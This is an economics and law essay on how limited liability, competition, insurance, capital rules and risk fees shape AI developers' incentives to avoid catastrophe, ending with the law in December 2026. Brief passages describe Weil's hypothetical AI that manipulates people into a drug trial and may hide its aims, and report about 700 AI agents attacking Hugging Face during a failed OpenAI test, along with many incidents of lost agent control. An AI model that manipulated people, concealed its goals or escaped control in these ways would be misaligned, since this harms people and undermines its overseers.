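Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models such a race. None of the players has limited liability, and a catastrophe hurts all of them in full. Each of N developers chooses a level x, where a higher x means fewer restrictions and a more powerful technology. Somewhere there is a danger threshold that nobody knows, and if any developer reaches it, everyone suffers the catastrophe. Its probability, F(x_max), therefore depends only on the highest level that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins the contest with probability

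x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α)

The exponent α measures how decisive a technological lead is. Between two rivals, the one with a 10 percent higher level wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3 and 95 percent when α is 30. Winning is worth π, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1.

A developer below the highest level can loosen its restrictions without adding risk, because the least cautious rival has already determined the risk. Loosening them improves its chance of winning, so in equilibrium (when no developer can gain by changing only its own choice) all developers choose the same level. The most reckless developer, the one with the highest π, determines how high that level must be, because it has the most to gain from going further and the others have reason to follow if it does.

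Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. If every rival has dropped all restrictions, a developer who keeps some is less likely to win and no safer. There may be safer equilibria as well, and Polborn notes that developers would reach the best of them if they moved one after another. But if α is high enough, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

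Suppose π is 0.1, so each developer fears the catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning, and the risk rises in proportion to x. In the safest equilibrium, two rivals face a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and a 42 percent chance when α is 30. A lone developer would win anyway, so it would have no reason to take any risk.

In Polborn's model, adding a third developer reduces the risk from 6.7 to 6.1 percent when α is 3. A small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide a contest among three developers than between two, and each developer suffers the whole catastrophe however many there are. With pollution, by contrast, each polluter suffers a smaller share of the damage as their number grows, so more polluters usually mean more pollution. Polborn proves his result for developers who value winning no more than they fear the catastrophe.

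Having more competitors seems to reduce the risk less than Polborn suggests, because his formula ensures only that very small increases in recklessness are unprofitable. With ten rivals and an α of 30, the formula gives a 21 percent chance of catastrophe, but a developer would then still gain by becoming 5 percent more reckless. If larger increases must also be unprofitable, the chance is about 34 percent.

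In Polborn's model, a race can be very dangerous even without limited liability, but limited liability makes it more dangerous. In the worked example, it reduces the owners' loss from $10 trillion to $500 billion, which makes Polborn's π twenty times larger. With two rivals and an α of 3, raising π from 0.005 to 0.1 raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.4 to 6.7 percent.

Trout adds that competition affects which safety problems developers work on. Fixing everyday errors wins customers, but preventing rare disasters mostly doesn't, and rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. A disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power, so a careless developer would bear only part of the commercial damage. As evidence that developers neglect safety, Trout cites hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband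 its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. But developers would also neglect safety if the limited liability argument were right, so this evidence does little to identify the cause.

### Overconfidence and honest disagreement

Trout cites research showing that technology founders tend to be unusually optimistic and overconfident. Venture capital also rewards long shots, and no AI company has yet experienced a major disaster. Making owners pay for all the damage would not correct these biases, because a fully liable developer that badly underestimated the risk would still release the model in the worked example.

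A developer that wrongly concludes its model is safe might not be biased, since informed people disagree widely about the risks of AI. But honest mistakes become more dangerous as the number of developers grows, because a single release can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one will is 41 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it applies even to developers who care only about the public good.

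Limited liability also weakens the incentive to find out who is right. The owners in the worked example would release the model whether the risk was 0.1 percent or 5 percent, so they have no financial reason to pay for research to find out which it is. With full liability, their decision would depend on the answer.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Amodei calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic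 also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The delay counts against the view that competition leaves developers no choice, but it does not show that Anthropic put the public before its owners. In the worked example's gamble, the owners of a company worth $1.3 trillion would pay up to $13.5 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of ruin. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $8 billion in revenue in six weeks, and it is still selling its current models. Selfish owners who thought the delay would remove such a risk could therefore have chosen it too, unless it meant losing a large part of the company's lead. Better security also helps the business by protecting the model from theft.

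Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by attracting staff whom its rivals also want. This resembles the version of Polborn's model in which developers move in turn and a cautious leader can expect others to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. This is some sign that others might follow, but Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the call, and doubts that companies should regulate themselves. A developer that was behind and short of money would find a delay much harder to afford.

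### What evidence would separate the two explanations?

Both sides agree that developers will probably take too little care to prevent catastrophes. They disagree about how large the losses might be compared with what developers are worth, and about whether developers would behave differently if their owners had more to lose.

The best evidence on how liability affects behaviour would come from a change in who pays for damage while competition stayed the same. Akey and Appel studied one such change, in parent companies' liability for their subsidiaries' pollution. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, examine another, a 2008 ruling that left the creditors of some bankrupt companies bearing the cost of certain pollution. Bond prices fell and loans became more expensive, so lenders clearly noticed the change. If a court made parent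 companies pay for damage done by their AI subsidiaries, researchers could check whether those subsidiaries became more cautious than independent developers facing the same rivals. An enforced agreement to slow AI development would allow the opposite test, because it would reduce competition without changing anyone's liability.

Anthropic's growth offers a weaker test. The owners of a $60 billion company would accept up to a 45 percent chance of ruin for a $50 billion gain, but the owners of a $1.3 trillion company would accept only up to 3.7 percent. If limited liability matters as much as its critics think, Anthropic should have become more cautious as its value rose, even with rivals close behind. The training delay fits that prediction, but Anthropic's models also became more dangerous over the same period, which could explain the delay equally well. Internal records of release decisions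 could better show whether managers worried more about the company's losses from a disaster or about what rivals were about to release.

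## What liability, insurance and capital rules would change

In the worked example, the release is expected to cause $95 billion of harm that the company could never pay for. A remedy that added $95 billion to the owners' expected costs would make them take all the harm into account. Adding just over $44.5 billion would be enough to stop this release, because the owners expect to gain only $44.5 billion from it.

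### Strict liability and punitive damages

Negligence law makes a developer pay only if it took too little care. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts apply this test narrowly. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. He expects them to treat an AI disaster the same way, asking whether the developer took the usual precautions but not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that took those precautions might owe nothing. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do when someone blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rather extend negligence law, partly by borrowing a rule about malfunctions from product liability.

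If the owners in the example thought negligence law would excuse them, their expected gain would be $49.5 billion. Strict liability would reduce that to $44.5 billion, but could not reduce it further because the company has only $500 billion to lose.

Weil therefore also wants courts to punish near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Weil would add punitive damages (a payment beyond compensation) for the risk that a similar system would have hidden its aims and waited for a chance to cause far greater harm.

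A near miss can cost the owners at most their $500 billion company. Punishing near misses would therefore add $95 billion to their expected costs only if the release had at least a 19 percent chance of causing a near miss that courts punish, and the punishment took the whole company. But a chance of about 8 percent would stop the release, because these owners refuse any gamble with more than a 9.1 percent chance of ruin.

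If near misses are more common, the penalty for each could be smaller. Weil considers a case with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. In the example, that would mean an average of ten near misses per release, and damages of $9.5 billion for each would cover the gap. He doubts that punitive damages would work for the most extreme risks if there were only ten near misses per catastrophe.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages for near misses would work at all. He thinks courts would struggle to identify which accidents point to a larger danger, their estimates would vary wildly, and developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. He also thinks the awards might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause. This seems the hardest objection to answer. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said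 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, a near miss that did $100 million of harm would support about $900 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of the $9.5 billion needed. If warning shots turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as with drugs.

### Compulsory insurance

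Suppose the law made the company buy $20 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. With a 1 percent chance of a payout, a fair premium would be $0.2 billion. The owners would still expect to gain $44.3 billion, and $94.8 billion of expected harm would remain uncompensated. The argument for compulsory insurance therefore depends on whether insurers would make developers safer.

Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research. But insurance makes customers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect.

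An insurer with $20 billion at risk would pay at most $0.2 billion to remove the danger in the example, while the owners would pay $5.5 billion. The insurer can therefore improve on the owners' precautions only by correcting something other than limited liability. It might judge the danger more soberly than an overconfident founder, or make all the leading developers take the same precaution so that none falls behind. Trout now emphasises these two causes, overconfidence and competition.

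His proposed mandate would cover only catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. He would like a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover the few leading developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer it alone owns, because the money at risk would still be the developer's own.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. If five members shared a $20 billion claim equally, each would lose $4 billion, including the four that didn't cause the catastrophe. At a 1 percent risk, each of those four would have an expected loss of $40 million, which would pay for many inspectors but is tiny compared with the gains from winning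 a race.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws its lessons from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already collected examples of failure. According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. A single mutual would not need to underprice, which answers part of the criticism. But the companies it inspects would also own it, and they might agree on standards that suit them all.

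The best evidence that compulsory insurance can work comes from Texas. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a rule that required oil and gas producers to buy a form of insurance, which made it harder for them to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. This strongly supports Shavell's theory, but the rule worked on small companies whose accidents insurers could afford to cover, so it is little evidence of how compulsory insurance would work for a $10 trillion loss. A similar rule might work on small businesses that adapt AI models for dangerous uses.

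### Capital requirements

A capital requirement makes a company hold a minimum amount of its own assets or equity against losses. If the owners in the example had to put in another $500 billion, they would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. Their expected loss would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion, but they would still release the model.

| Owners' assets at stake | Highest probability they accept | Expected harm left unpaid |
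|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 9.1% | $95 billion |
| $1 trillion | 4.8% | $90 billion |
| $2 trillion | 2.4% | $80 billion |
| $5 trillion | 0.99% | $50 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.5% | $0 |

The owners would refuse the 1 percent gamble only if they had almost $5 trillion at stake, about 35 times the total Anthropic has raised.

Shavell's 2005 paper compares asset requirements with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement gives companies that meet it more reason to take care, but it can also keep out companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. For example, a startup might have a product worth $20 million and a 1 percent chance of causing $1.5 billion in damage. The expected harm is only $15 million, but a rule requiring $1.5 billion in assets would shut the startup out. Compulsory insurance would let it operate by buying cover for about $15 million. Shavell prefers insurance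 when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because otherwise full cover leaves customers with little reason to be careful.

Trout objects that capital requirements can make financial distress worse. Money a developer must keep in reserve cannot pay for computing in a bad year, and in Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company struggling to survive spends less on care. This objection is strong against a rule that requires idle cash but weaker against rules like those for banks, which limit how much of their funding they can borrow and let them invest the money. A company with less debt is also less likely to go bankrupt. However, a developer like Anthropic already gets most of its money from shareholders, so a limit on borrowing might not change much.

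### Rivals, controlling owners and a government fee

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes making the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. With four rivals worth $500 billion each, victims could collect up to $2.5 trillion, and the unpaid expected harm would fall from $95 billion to $75 billion. The responsible company's owners would still lose only $500 billion, so only pressure from the rivals could change their behaviour. Each rival would expect to lose $5 billion from the release, so together they would pay up to $20 billion to remove the risk. Friedman hopes they would monitor one another and share safety tools.

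One objection is that a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a reckless one. Friedman would charge riskier companies a larger share, using a formula based on things like computing power and AI revenue. But those measure a developer's size better than its carelessness, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one.

LoPucki favours Nina Mendelson's proposal to remove limited liability only from shareholders who control the company, which would avoid having to sue every small investor. Suppose a founder controls the company in the example with a 20 percent stake worth $100 billion and has another $300 billion elsewhere. The founder's share of the gain is $10 billion. With $400 billion to lose instead of $100 billion, the founder would accept a risk of up to 2.4 percent instead of 9.1 percent. In this example, controller liability would make the founder more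 cautious, but victims would expect to recover only $3 billion more.

LoPucki's proposal would make a parent company such as SpaceX liable for harm caused by its AI subsidiary. It would have less effect at Anthropic, because a trust rather than a shareholder can choose most of the board. To reach owners who hold their shares abroad, LoPucki would require controllers to accept the jurisdiction of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States.

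Of the remedies here, only a government fee based on the risk could close the whole gap. Trout's 2024 paper proposes a compulsory programme that would charge developers for each large training run. If the government charged the company in the example $95 billion for the release, the owners would expect to lose $50.5 billion by going ahead, the same as if they had to pay for all the harm. The fee would also reward precautions that liability does not. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would cut the fee from $95 billion to $5 billion.

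Setting the right price is difficult. The United States charged nuclear plants for a similar government guarantee based on their maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run them more safely. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, and reward people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most other people are honest. Developers would still want to report low risks, so he suggests ignoring a company's own answer when setting its fee.

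He concedes that the method needs more testing. If the experts put the risk at 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent, the fee would be only $9.5 billion and the release would go ahead. If they made the opposite mistake, the fee would block a worthwhile release.

### The case for capping liability or regulating directly

A developer that correctly estimated the risk and paid for all the harm might still be too cautious. Suppose users would gain $100 billion from the release in the example, on top of the company's $50 billion. The expected benefit would be $148.5 billion, more than the $100 billion of expected harm, but fully liable owners would refuse to release because they would receive only $49.5 billion of that benefit.

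Hou (2023), in *Limited Liability*, models a company that chooses how careful to be and how much to produce. Full liability encourages care but makes production more expensive, so the company produces too little. Limited liability leads to more production and less care, and is the better rule when outsiders benefit greatly from what the company produces. As competition increases, companies produce closer to the right amount anyway, so the case for full liability gets stronger.

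Weil answers the general worry about innovation by arguing that if the benefits exceed the risk, developers should be willing to bear it, as should their customers through higher prices. But developers cannot charge for benefits to people other than their customers, and they usually cannot charge each customer the full value of the product. Hou's model has unclear implications for AI because there are few leading developers but they compete fiercely. Weil also rejects the cap on nuclear operators' liability as a precedent because he thinks caps make sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

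Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars that can cause both ordinary accidents and disasters too large for companies to be held fully liable. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can help, because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy. It can also lead to efficient research on extreme risks when that research reduces ordinary risks too. But liability cannot produce the right amount of research aimed specifically at extreme risks. In the later version in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting those risks can do better. These findings are a problem for Weil's plan, because penalties for small accidents may mostly encourage research that prevents small accidents.

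The main recommendation from one economic model of AI regulation has changed since its first version. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. When testing was cheap, combining it with liability came close to the best outcome, even with limited liability. In the 2026 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that regulators cannot tell by how much. Liability then fails because optimistic developers expect to owe too little. A fee based on the regulator's own estimate does better, but in the model the ideal fee depends partly on what the developer believes, and developers would lie about their beliefs to pay less.

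The revised model favours a two-stage rule instead. The regulator either allows a full release or limits the AI model to a test group, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. This still works when developers have limited liability, because the regulator controls the release itself instead of trying to make it expensive. But the result depends on two generous assumptions: the regulator's estimate of the risk is the standard for judging the outcome, and a test reveals the danger without causing the catastrophe.

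### The law in December 2026

During an OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

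This is close to the kind of near miss that Weil wants courts to punish, but California is not asking for damages based on what might have happened. It is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, the return of money and profits, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be much larger. The court order may matter more than the penalties, and it would work more like regulation than like a price on risk.

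The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than such rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays when an agent goes rogue. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan effort by several senators to impose civil and criminal liability.

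Liability can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes California's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The Trump administration seems to share the worry about disclosure. Its AI task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Weil's punitive damages would discourage such reports unless courts were more lenient toward developers that came forward.

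In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Anthropic supported "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes", but only if their safety plans fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so best practices may not be good enough. Under Anthropic's standard, the company in the worked example could follow best practices and owe nothing after causing $10 trillion in damage.

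Private insurance is not filling the gap. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and Anthropic has warned investors that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The United States generally does not require companies to hold a minimum amount of insurance or capital, and AI developers appear to be no exception. Some other countries have general capital requirements, but the amounts are tiny. Hou puts the minimum for public companies at €25,000 in the European Union and £50,000 in England and Wales.
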